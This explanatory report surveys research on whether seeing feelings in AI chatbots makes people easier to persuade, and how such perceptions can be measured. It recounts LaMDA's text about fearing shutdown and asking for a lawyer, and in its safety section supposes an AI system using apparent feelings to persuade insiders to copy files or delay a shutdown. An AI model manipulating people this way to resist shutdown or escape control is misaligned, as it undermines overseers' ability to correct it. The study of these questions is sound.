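# Does seeing feelings in an AI system make people easier to persuade, and how can this be measured?

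## What the question means

Perceived sentience is a person's belief or impression that a system can feel, whether or not it can. Chatbots that run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, now converse so well that a sizeable minority of users have at some point thought one was sentient. These chatbots can also change people's minds. The question here is whether seeing feelings in an AI system makes a person easier for that system to persuade, or more willing to do what it asks. Whether any AI system does feel is a separate question, and answering it would not settle this one, because people act on what they believe about a machine.

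### Dawkins, Lemoine and their chatbots

In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who is famous for his scepticism, published an essay about nearly two days of conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had given it the text of a novel he was writing, and its comments moved him to type, "you may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He named his conversation partner Claudia. A hostile blog post, Pharyngula's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026), reproduces a passage in which he wrote that when he suspected Claudia might not be conscious, he kept the suspicion to himself "for fear of hurting her feelings". The line is partly self-mocking, but by his own account he held back an objection because of how the chatbot might feel.

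Dawkins knew that chatbots flatter, and in a second essay, *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), he described testing for it. He asked one fresh copy of Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst American president and another whether Trump was the best, and got much the same noncommittal answer from both. He still found it extremely hard not to treat Claudia and a second Claude, Claudius, as "genuine friends". When an automated reminder about long conversations and drifting judgement appeared in the exchange, he put it down to "the mothership getting bossy", using "the mothership" to mean the training behind all Claudes. By November he was less sure of his conclusion, answering "I don't know" when Hoskin asked in *Dawkins's leap of faith* whether he still believed it.

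The precedent is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2021 began testing the company's chatbot system LaMDA for discriminatory language and came to believe that it was a person. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reported that LaMDA changed his mind about the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect its own existence unless a human orders otherwise or a human would come to harm. The law had always sounded to Lemoine like a recipe for mechanical slaves. LaMDA replied with a question about whether a butler is a slave. Lemoine said that a butler is paid, and LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine later invited a lawyer to his house to talk to the system. Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, relays his remark that "LaMDA asked me to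 get an attorney for it."

Both stories suggest that perceived sentience makes people easier to persuade, but neither can show it. Dawkins admired Claudia's intelligence before he worried about its feelings, and that admiration alone might have made him deferential. Lemoine told Tiku that the reply about money "led me down the rabbit hole", so the exchange that changed his view of robots also strengthened his belief that he was talking to a person. That belief may have made him easier to persuade, being persuaded may have led him to the belief, or each may have reinforced the other. To find out, a researcher has to change what people believe about a system's feelings while keeping the conversation the same.

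### What perceived sentience is, and its neighbours

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a US national survey that explained sentience to respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". This report uses "feelings" in that sense. People attribute feelings to AI in degrees, and sometimes the attribution is not quite a belief. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes unironic attributions, which a person would stand by on reflection, from ironic ones, like a reader's about a character in a novel. Lemoine's attribution was plainly unironic, since he risked his job on it. Dawkins's is harder to classify. Someone who says "I don't know" in November may have had a powerful impression in May, and that impression may have been enough to keep him quiet. The definition of seeing feelings therefore covers impressions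 as well as beliefs.

Several other perceptions accompany perceived sentience and are easily mistaken for it, starting with perceived intelligence. Dawkins concluded that an AI system was conscious because it gave a subtle reading of a novel. In *Dawkins* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne objected that this appears to conflate thinking with consciousness, which he says requires sensations such as pain or joy. The chess computer Deep Blue plays intelligently, but few would call it conscious. Most people seem to distinguish intelligence from consciousness. The 975 Americans whom Ladak and colleagues surveyed credited AI systems with a modest ability to plan, but rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

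Human-likeness is another related concept. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) uses that word for what an agent displays, such as a human face or talk about an inner life, and "anthropomorphism" for the inference an observer draws from the display. The distinction is useful because either can occur without the other. Nobody thinks a shop mannequin has feelings, even though it looks human, while nearly everybody thinks a dog does, even though it looks nothing like a human. Warmth is also distinct from feeling, since a greeting card can express warmth without anyone thinking the card feels anything.

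A person can see feelings in a chatbot without thinking that a human is typing. According to Lodewick, Lemoine said of LaMDA, "It is not a human, and it knows it's not a human." Someone who thinks a human is typing will assume feelings too, along with motives, a reputation and a life outside the conversation, so an experiment that compares "human" with "AI" changes far more than perceived sentience. Sundar and Nass (2000) used a version of that comparison in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave all participants an identical interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. Such a statement about who or what produced a message is a source label. The same method can be used for the present question if the label is about whether the machine feels and all participants know that it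 is a machine.

### The two dimensions of mind perception

The split between thinking and feeling has an empirical basis in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, among them an infant, an adult woman, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs of characters and asked about either one of 18 mental capacities, such as the ability to feel pain, or a personal judgement about the characters. Visitors completed 2,399 surveys.

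The researchers then averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, a technique for summarising many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores. Two scores accounted for 97% of the variation. The first, which they named experience, accounted for more of it and covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Because emotion recognition belongs to agency, a chatbot that correctly tells a user he sounds sad has, on this scheme, shown a sign of intelligence but not of feeling.

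Experience and agency correlated with different moral judgements. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. When they asked which would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a moral patient, and a being that can do wrong a moral agent. People appear to treat things as moral patients when they see them as able to feel, which is the main reason to expect that perceived sentience could affect behaviour in a way that perceived intelligence does not.

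The correlations are across 13 characters and use averages over many respondents. They show that people hesitate to harm the kinds of thing they see as feeling. The study did not test whether a particular person would treat a particular chatbot differently after coming to see feelings in it. People do vary in what they see, at least with robots. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* notes that individuals differ in how much agency and how much experience they see in the same machine.

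### Social behaviour without the belief

Long before chatbots were fluent, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to other people, an idea they called the media equation. According to the communication textbook A First Look, the sights and sounds of media bring out social responses that people have built up over a lifetime of dealing with humans.

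Their best-known demonstration concerned politeness. Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance, some on that same computer and others on a different one. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher, as people do when someone asks them in person how he did. Participants adamantly denied being polite to the computer. Nass said in VentureBeat's *New book says we relate to our computers like humans* that they unconsciously did not want to "hurt the computer's feelings".

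Dawkins used almost exactly the same phrase thirty years later, but he knew what he was doing and said so, while Nass's participants would have rejected the description. In a 2000 review of this line of work, Nass and Moon concluded that people were applying overlearned habits and that anthropomorphism could not explain their behaviour. Polite or friendly behaviour towards a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that the user thinks it has feelings. If people treat machines socially even when they regard them as mindless, perceived sentience matters for this question only so far as it adds to what they would have done anyway.

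### Four outcomes

"Easier to persuade" can mean several things, and studies of AI influence often measure one and describe it as another.

| Outcome | What a researcher records | How it can occur without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change | Attitudes after a message or conversation, compared with a control group | A reader accepts an argument and does nothing about it |
| Compliance | Whether the person does what the system asks | A user puts off deleting a chat because its text pleaded, with no opinion changed |
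| Reliance on answers | How often the person adopts the system's answer | A driver follows a navigation app he thinks mediocre |
| Self-reported trust | Ratings on a questionnaire | A user calls a chatbot trustworthy and checks everything it produces |

The persuasion effect is the change in belief relative to the control. A common measure of reliance is the advice-taking rate, the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the system's answer. Susceptibility is the size of the persuasion effect, or the rate of compliance, for a given person who holds a given belief about the system.

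Lemoine showed belief change when he changed his mind about Asimov's law, and compliance when he called the lawyer. Dawkins showed reliance when his hearing aid failed. He tried one test after another at Claudius's suggestion, without success, and then a human specialist fixed it at once. Dawkins's silence about Claudia's consciousness doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories, since nobody had asked him to keep quiet, but it resembles compliance with a request he imagined.

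A further distinction, between persuasion by reasons and manipulation, applies to all of these. Persuasion by reasons offers considerations that bear on whether a claim is true or an action is worth taking. Manipulation works by other means, typically by exploiting a weakness or an irrelevant emotion, and it tends to stop working once the person sees how it worked. Appeals to feeling can be either. If a system could suffer, its distress would be a good reason not to cause more of it, but no reason to believe the system's claims about immigration or vaccines. Researchers looking for manipulation through perceived sentience should therefore use topics unrelated to the system's welfare. Lemoine's butler exchange falls somewhere between reasoning and manipulation. It had the form of an argument, but the deciding step was LaMDA's statement about its own needs, which carries weight only with a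 listener who already thinks LaMDA might have needs.

### From cue to outcome

The suspected causal chain has four links. It starts with a cue, such as a chatbot writing that it is glad the user came back. The user takes the cue as a sign of feeling, which is the attribution. The attribution then acts through one or more of four routes to produce one of the outcomes above.

Trust is the most obvious route. A speaker with feelings may seem sincere, or seem to care how things turn out for the listener, and people take more advice from someone who cares. Another route is resistance. People guard against those who want something from them, partly by counterarguing, which means raising objections aloud or in their heads. They may be less guarded with a machine that appears to want nothing, in which case seeing a mind in it would make them more guarded. The harm judgements in Gray and colleagues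 suggest a route through sympathy, in which people do things for a being to avoid hurting it. Attachment builds up over repeated contact, as the user comes to value the relationship and has something to lose by disagreeing.

These routes can have different effects. Trust and attachment should raise susceptibility and restored resistance should lower it, while sympathy mostly affects how people respond to requests and may not change their opinions. Sympathy can also interfere with resistance, as it did when Dawkins withheld his objection to be kind. Suppose that seeing feelings in a chatbot builds enough trust to add three points to the average shift in opinion on a 100-point scale, and provokes enough counterarguing to take three points away. An experimenter who measured only the total would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the belief has no influence on persuasion.

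A stronger emotional cue can make an AI system seem less human-like. Jang and colleagues gave 193 university students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that spoke about its own experiences not at all, a little, or in depth. When the counsellor looked human, ratings generally rose with the depth of disclosure. When it looked like a machine, students felt closest to it after a little disclosure and less close after a lot, and trust followed the same pattern. Going from a little disclosure to a lot also made the machine-like counsellor seem less human-like. Each condition had only about 32 students, and each student had one brief conversation, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. The study also measured only ratings and did not test whether anyone took advice. Its results are still enough to rule out the assumption that more emotional language means more perceived feeling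 and therefore more influence.

Warm language may persuade people directly, whether or not they think its source has feelings. People can also come to see more feeling in a system because it has just won an argument with them, as may have happened with Lemoine.

### Why it matters for AI safety

If seeing feelings in an AI system does make people easier to persuade, a system could gain influence by seeming to feel, regardless of how good its arguments are. It would not need real feelings or a plan to deceive. Training it on what users like would be enough, if users liked signs of affection. Shevlin stresses that companies have chosen to make their systems humanlike, and warns that users who falsely attribute mental states to these systems may misplace their trust and empathy.

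Ordinary caution may offer little protection. Mishra (2026), in *This View of Life*, draws on the idea that people check testimony for warning signs, such as incoherence or a suspicious motive, and provisionally accept it if they find none. Among humans, warmth is informative because it takes attention the giver could have directed elsewhere. A language model can produce any amount of warmth without giving up attention in this way, so its warmth may not indicate what human warmth does. But Mishra's argument concerns fluency and warmth in general. It would hold even for a user who was certain that the machine felt nothing, so it leaves open what attributing feelings to the machine adds.

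The stakes are highest when the request concerns the system itself. LaMDA produced text saying that it feared being turned off and that this would be "exactly like death". Lemoine, an employee with inside access, later brought in a lawyer and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee, and Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality. An AI system that could reliably persuade people in his position to copy files, delay a shutdown or lobby on its behalf would have a way to escape human control without hacking.

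The opposite result would matter just as much. If seeing feelings in an AI system mainly made people resist persuasion, they would be most open to a system that seemed to feel and want nothing. A developer who removed every sign of emotion to protect users would then have made the system more persuasive.

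## How perceived sentience is measured

Whether a person sees feelings in a chatbot cannot be observed directly, so nearly all research on the subject relies on asking people. The shortest method is a single question. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences".

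The question is quick to ask and makes it easy to compare years, but the answers are hard to interpret. Someone who gives a 10 may think there is a small chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or may feel sure that it is conscious to a small degree. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* also reports a warning from the researchers behind an earlier survey that non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness, the technical term for having experiences at all, as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. People also seem to base their answers partly on how intelligent they think ChatGPT is. Among the 410 participants, the consciousness rating rose with how much feeling they attributed to ChatGPT and, less steeply, with how much thinking they attributed to it. A high score can therefore come from someone who, like Dawkins, is mainly impressed by how clever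 the chatbot is.

### Rating many capacities

Colombatto and colleagues also asked about 20 specific mental states, in the form "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?" They chose ten to represent intelligence (attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning) and ten to represent experience (admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief and resentment). Ratings on the same 1 to 100 scale averaged 59 for the intelligence items and 12 for the experience items.

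To check that the 20 ratings measure two things, the researchers ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. People who rate ChatGPT high on happiness tend to rate it high on hope too, so those two ratings carry much the same information. The analysis combines the ratings into a score, a weighted sum chosen to capture the most variation between participants. It then finds a second score that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. A rating's loading is how closely it follows a score, and the ratings with high loadings show what the score measures. Happiness, enjoyment, passion, hope and relief had high loadings on one score, which the researchers called experience. Memory, deciding, communication, intelligence and knowing had high loadings on the other, which they called intelligence.

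Experience accounted for 45.3% of the variation and intelligence for 18.8%. If all 20 ratings count equally, experience captured as much variation as about nine ratings, and intelligence as much as nearly four. The 97% in Gray and colleagues came from averages over respondents, which remove most individual disagreement. Colombatto and colleagues compared different people's ratings of one chatbot, as a persuasion study must. The percentages also depend on which items the survey includes. With five items about feelings and fifteen about thinking, intelligence would probably have accounted for more variation than experience, so the 45.3% does not mean that feelings are more prominent than thinking in people's view of ChatGPT.

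In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 US adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how capable large language models are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Using factor analysis, they sorted the items into three groups, which they called emotional, cognitive and physiological. These factors accounted for 26.4%, 14.6% and 4.8% of the variation, respectively. The average rating was 1.75 for emotional items, 4.6 for cognitive items and 1.12 for physiological items.

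The label "emotional" is misleading because the group includes having free will, having thoughts, having intentions and holding beliefs, none of which is a feeling. These items were grouped together because people who attribute one of them to a language model tend to attribute the others, and few people attribute any. In a follow-up with a shorter survey, Chen and colleagues measured the whole group using only those four items and being self-aware, so a participant could score high without thinking that a language model can feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. The team also dropped six items from the longer list, including "experiencing pain", after a pilot with eight people suggested that it contained too many items about sensing and feeling.

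Ladak and colleagues asked only two questions, how far an entity can experience "physical or emotional pain" and how far it can experience pleasure. The two answers agreed almost perfectly, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1). Some of that agreement comes from the range of things participants rated, which ran from a plate to an adult human. It would probably be lower if everyone rated the same chatbot. Still, pain and pleasure are closer to the definition of sentience than anything on the longer lists.

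### Why general anthropomorphism scales are too broad

Many studies use a ready-made scale for anthropomorphism. In the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), participants rate how far things such as television sets, cars, fish and the wind have intentions, emotions, free will or consciousness. The scale measures a general tendency to attribute minds to nonhuman things. This is useful to know about a participant, but it doesn't show what they believe about a particular chatbot. Someone who attributes emotions to cars may still be quite certain that ChatGPT feels nothing.

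Changing what the question asks about solves part of the problem. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) does this with the item "To what extent do conversational chatbots have minds of their own?", although the researchers put it to language models, not people. The phrase "minds of their own" still covers thinking as well as feeling.

In the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues designed for robots, participants rate a machine between pairs of opposites. Its anthropomorphism scale includes machinelike to humanlike, unconscious to conscious, and moving rigidly to moving elegantly. Only one pair concerns consciousness, and the one about movement does not apply to a text chatbot. If a chattier chatbot scores higher overall, a researcher cannot tell whether users see more feeling in it or just find its writing more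 natural.

In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular users of the companion chatbot Replika and 135 non-users. They drew on Bartneck's work but scored experience, consciousness, agency and human-likeness separately. The non-users had to imagine having a relationship with Replika, so a comparison between the groups is not very reliable, but the separate scores are a good model.

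### How many people see feelings in AI

Published figures vary widely, mostly because researchers ask in different ways. In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming put the 1 to 100 question to 300 US adults, and 67% answered above 1. The University of Waterloo reported this as two-thirds of people thinking that tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness", though a rating of 2 out of 100 was enough to be counted. In the 2024 sample of 410, 57% answered above 1. The mean fell from 25.6 to 21.5, and the median was 6. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the fall reflects differences between the two samples rather than a change in people's views.

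Researchers can also measure perceived sentience by asking people for a probability. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a national sample of 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They explained subjective experience to participants, giving perceiving and feeling pleasure or pain as examples, then asked some of them how likely it was that any AI system already had it. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%.

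Far fewer people say that AI is sentient when they have to choose between yes, no and not sure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% of a nationally representative US sample said that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said they do not and 38% were not sure. In an earlier round of the same survey, reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), about 20% thought that some AI was already sentient and 10% thought that ChatGPT was.

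Pauketat and colleagues also put their questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, the online panel from which Colombatto, Chen and Ladak recruited. Only 11% of them said yes, and 64% said no. Prolific users were more than twice as likely to have had a conversation with an AI or robot, but differences in experience and demographics did not explain their lower ratings of AI minds. Studies on Prolific may therefore understate how common perceived sentience is.

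More recent figures add little. Chen and colleagues repeated ten of their items in August 2025, nine months after the first round. The emotional ratings hardly changed, from 2.14 to 2.19 out of 7, while the cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.22. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports a far higher figure, with 68% of 1,000 Americans agreeing, but the question combined all three, so respondents could agree on the basis of animals alone.

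Average ratings need a reference point. Participants in Ladak and colleagues' study gave a plate an average of 3.6 out of 100 for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. Presumably few of them believe plates can feel either, so careless or playful answers may explain why a chatbot averages a few points above zero.

### What a pile-up at the bottom does to a correlation

Of the 410 people who rated ChatGPT's consciousness in 2024, 175 gave the lowest possible answer. Someone who finds the idea absurd and someone who merely thinks it very unlikely both have to choose 1, so the scale hides any difference between them. A simple case gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the strength of people's belief and their response to persuasion follow a joint normal distribution with a true correlation of ρ, and that everyone below a certain strength of belief gets the lowest score. A researcher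 would then observe

r = ρ × (1 − p) / s

where p is the share of people at the bottom and s is the standard deviation of the cut-off scores, if that of the full scores is 1. With 43% at the bottom, s is about 0.65 and a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.27. With 80% at the bottom, s is about 0.31 and the same correlation shrinks to 0.20. A pile-up of this kind can make a modest relationship hard to detect, but it cannot turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

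The few people at the top of the scale can also have a large effect on the ordinary Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to people far from the mean. With a mean of 21.5, a participant who answers 100 contributes nearly 15 times as much to the spread of the ratings as one who answers 1.

Colombatto and colleagues correlated the consciousness rating with advice-taking in several ways. The Pearson correlation was −0.10. The Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order and so limits the influence of extreme answers, was −0.07. When they excluded everyone who gave the lowest rating, 1, both correlations were −0.14. All four correlations are weak, and the choice of method makes little difference. Excluding the people who answered 1 also changes the question, because it removes those with the firmest view.

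Half the sample answered 6 or less, so the correlation mostly compares people who are certain that ChatGPT is not conscious with people who are nearly certain. We can learn little from it about someone like Lemoine, and no statistical method can make up for having so few believers. Researchers can look for believers among users of companion apps, who tended to give ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings in the 2024 sample, but these users probably differ from other people in many other ways.

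### "It seems conscious" and "it is conscious"

*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge do not have them. The impression can persist despite what the user believes, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them the same length. A questionnaire that asks only whether a system is conscious will miss this impression, because these users will answer no.

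Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both how conscious AI seems to people and whether they believe it really is conscious. About 2,000 UK adults talked every weekday for four weeks to one of several versions of a language model. Some versions were cold and formal, while others were relationship-seeking, showing warmth, simulated emotion and personal interest in order to build a bond. Afterwards the participants rated how conscious AI seems when they interact with it, and answered five questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, is self-aware, and feels pleasure and pain. Those who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 11.0 points higher on how conscious AI seems, on a 100-point scale, but only 4.9 points higher on whether it really is conscious and has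 feelings.

The two measures contain different questions, so the exact size of the gap between them means little, but a study with only one of them would have missed part of the change. It is not yet clear which matters more for persuasion. People cry at films without believing that the characters exist, and they may also sympathize with a chatbot without believing that it has feelings. But someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's account of its own suffering probably relies more on a considered belief.

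Kirk and colleagues asked about AI in general. A persuasion study should name the system the participant has just used, because a person can see no feelings in AI in general and still see them in that system.

### Confidence and the order of questions

An answer of 50 on a 100-point scale can mean "half conscious", "even odds" or "no idea". A separate question about confidence helps distinguish these meanings. Members of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey rated their confidence in their forecasts at 53% on average, about the level the survey labelled "somewhat confident". People with so little confidence may be easy to persuade, and their answers may change from one week to the next.

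Confidence can also change while the belief stays the same. Before their survey, Chen and colleagues showed most participants a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Taken together, the viewers credited language models with about as many capacities as people who saw no video did, but they were more confident in their answers (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7). If persuasion rose after such a video, an experimenter might attribute the rise to a change in perceived sentience when participants had only become more confident in what they already believed.

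Researchers must also decide whether to measure perceived sentience before or after the conversation. Participants who have just rated a chatbot's capacity for fear and pleasure will start the conversation with its possible feelings in mind, which could make them gentler or more suspicious. Asking afterwards avoids this, but by then the conversation may have changed their beliefs about the chatbot.

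Colombatto and colleagues randomised whether people rated ChatGPT's consciousness before or after receiving its advice. The average rating was 24.2 among those who rated it afterwards and 18.7 among those who rated it first. The difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, slightly favoured no difference. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who had watched the tool or companion video gave lower cognitive ratings if they had first worked with a model's sometimes faulty answers. The emotional ratings showed no such effect. Perceived intelligence may therefore be more sensitive to task order than perceived feeling, though neither result is strong enough to justify ignoring task order in a new study.

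### Signs in behaviour

People may not admit to seeing feelings in a machine, or may not know that they do, so Colombatto and colleagues suggest that implicit behavioural markers could reveal more than a questionnaire. Possible markers include thanking a chatbot, apologising to it, calling it "she", or hesitating to delete it. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye, and used that choice as a measure of attachment.

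Being polite to a machine or calling it "she" is not a reliable sign of perceived sentience. Nass's participants were polite to computers but denied it, and sailors call a ship "she" without thinking it can feel. Moral concern is not a reliable sign either. Participants in Ladak and colleagues' study gave a Roomba vacuum cleaner 4.9 out of 100 for the capacity to feel, but 18.4 when asked how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserved. The higher score may reflect concern for its owner or about waste.

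Persuasion research also risks circularity. If a user agrees not to delete a chat because the chatbot pleaded, a researcher cannot count this both as evidence that the user saw feelings in the chatbot and as an effect of seeing them. Any behavioural sign of perceived sentience has to come from a different part of the study than the outcome.

### Items for a persuasion study

A workable set of questions is short enough to add to an existing persuasion experiment. It asks about experience, intelligence and warmth separately, and covers both senses of experience that Kirk and colleagues distinguished.

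| Score | What participants rate, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Experience: belief | How far this system can really feel pleasure, pain and fear, and whether it is aware of anything |
| Experience: impression | How far it seemed to feel these things during the conversation |
| Confidence | How sure they are of their answers about experience |
| Intelligence | How well it can reason, plan, remember and know things |
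| Warmth | How friendly, kind and pleasant its replies were |

The warmth items have to describe the replies, not the system's attitude. "Caring" would be a poor choice, because a participant who thinks the chatbot truly cares has already credited it with a feeling. A pilot study should include a factor analysis to check that the warmth and experience items form separate factors for the chatbot being studied.

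Participants should also rate a rock or a plate on the experience items, to show what careless answers look like, and say whether they thought a human was typing. A "not sure" option keeps people without an opinion from inventing a number. Most participants should answer all these questions after persuasion is measured, but a randomly chosen group should answer the belief items beforehand. If that group responds differently to the chatbot, the questions have influenced the result. Researchers should enter each score separately in the analysis and report the share of people at the bottom of the experience scale alongside the mean.

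## What makes people see feelings in a machine, and what else those cues change

A researcher who can separately measure how much feeling, intelligence and warmth people see in a chatbot can look for experimental treatments that change only perceived feeling. Each possible treatment needs a manipulation check, which measures whether it changed the belief it was meant to change, and a check for side effects on other beliefs. If a treatment makes a chatbot seem both more sentient and more intelligent, either change could explain a rise in persuasion.

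In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) argues for more research on what causes people to see consciousness in AI, because existing methods can answer that question, while nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. To study these causes, researchers have so far changed what people hear about language models in general, described imaginary systems that feel, varied what a chatbot writes, and argued openly that digital minds can be sentient.

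### Presenting language models as companions

Chen and colleagues' videos are the easiest treatment to use because every participant can then talk to the same chatbot. Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and a similar section on training data. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, and the tool video gave tips on writing prompts. In the companion video, the narrator compared a conversation with a language model to one with "a close friend who truly cares about you".

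People who watched the companion video rated the emotional capacities of language models at 2.15 out of 7 on average, against 1.62 for everyone else. They also rated cognitive capacities higher, at 5.00 against 4.47, so the video raised both ratings by the same amount, 0.53 points. It also made language models seem more human-like (2.62 against 2.15). Ratings of physiological capacities hardly differed, which suggests that viewers were not just giving higher scores to everything.

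The script helps explain why the two ratings rose together. The narrator credited language models with social intelligence and an understanding of human experience, and ended by calling them "social and intelligent beings". The animation showed the model as a robot, where the other videos showed a box labelled "LLM". Cutting the claims about intelligence might not be enough to separate the ratings, because viewers drew conclusions beyond the script. When Chen and colleagues left the five capacities the video had mentioned out of their analysis, the overall effect remained.

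Some of the increase may come from participants following instructions. The researchers asked viewers to answer from their prior experience "and what you learned in the video", so a viewer could report the narrator's opinion without sharing it. The study also excluded programmers and people with more than basic knowledge of AI, who might have been harder to sway. The effect does seem repeatable, since it appeared again in the second round.

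The choice of comparison video also matters. Companion viewers trusted the output of language models less than tool viewers did (4.31 against 4.77), but the tool video contained practical advice and left people more confident about using the technology than those who saw no video. A researcher who compared only these two groups could wrongly conclude that seeing feelings in a machine lowers trust, when the tool video's short lesson in prompting may have raised it.

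### Describing a machine that feels

A written description can produce a much larger change. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults, who read about an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. In the experiment on sentience, half the participants read that Corion has moods and felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze entered the room. The other half read that Corion cannot sense or feel anything. On average, the first group rated Corion's sentience at 69 out of 100, and the second group rated it at 6.

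Perceived autonomy rose by about 37 points as well, although the description was about sensing and feeling. The reverse happened in a separate experiment. Readers who learned that Corion sets its own goals and turns itself on rated its autonomy at 75 instead of 12, and its sentience about 30 points higher. Readers apparently infer one trait from the other, since the sentient things they know, such as people and dogs, also act on their own.

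In the last two experiments, every description said whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, so readers had less to infer. Describing Corion as sentient now had a much smaller effect on how autonomous it seemed. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, fell from 1.64 to a little over 0.4, judging by the reported test statistics. A general score for mind perception still rose steeply with sentience, but it averages questions about feeling and thinking, so it cannot show how much perceived intelligence changed.

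Descriptions of sentience also slightly increased moral consideration. In the experiment that varied only sentience, they raised perceived sentience by 2.91 standard deviations and the belief that considerations of fairness apply to AI by 0.26. The moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, so readers may have cared more about Corion than their answers show. Averaged over all outcomes and experiments, sentience had a larger effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70).

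Perceived threat followed a different pattern. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the experiment that left autonomy unspecified, which suggests that people worry about a machine with feelings mainly when they assume it also has its own goals. If participants in a persuasion study became more guarded after reading that a chatbot can feel, the cause might be the autonomy they had inferred rather than the feelings themselves.

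The jump from 6 to 69 probably overstates how much a description would change people's view of a real chatbot. Corion is a character in a text, and readers can accept that he enjoys a breeze much as they accept that a character in a novel is in love. People are more sceptical when a description leaves room for doubt. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites research in which participants credited a "digital human" with only about half as much sentience as a biological one, even though both were described as having the same capacity for suffering and pleasure. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 people imagined dealing with future systems that look, behave and function just like humans. On average, they rated even the most advanced systems as about as conscious as an ant, although individual ratings of the more advanced systems varied widely.

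People rated a system as more conscious when they formed an emotional connection with it, when experts endorsed the idea that it was conscious, and when it had a body or was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Ratings rose most when an AI was described as having gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories. Most of these details would be poor treatments in a persuasion experiment, because an emotional connection may itself make people easier to persuade, and a body or a human past makes a system more human-like. Expert endorsement is more promising because researchers can vary it while keeping the conversation the same. It might still make the system sound more advanced, so they would also have to measure perceived intelligence.

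### What the chatbot writes

Many current chatbots deny being conscious. When Comșa asked Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 if it was conscious, the answer was a clear no, followed by "I don't have a 'self' behind the screen". But a chatbot's text contains many other cues, and Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ones matter in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*. Three researchers scored 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus on eight cues, such as knowledge, fluency, empathy with the user, emotions of its own, and self-reflection. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious each one seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

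The researchers fitted a separate equation to each participant's 99 ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × self-reflection + b₂ × emotion + … + b₈ × fluency + error

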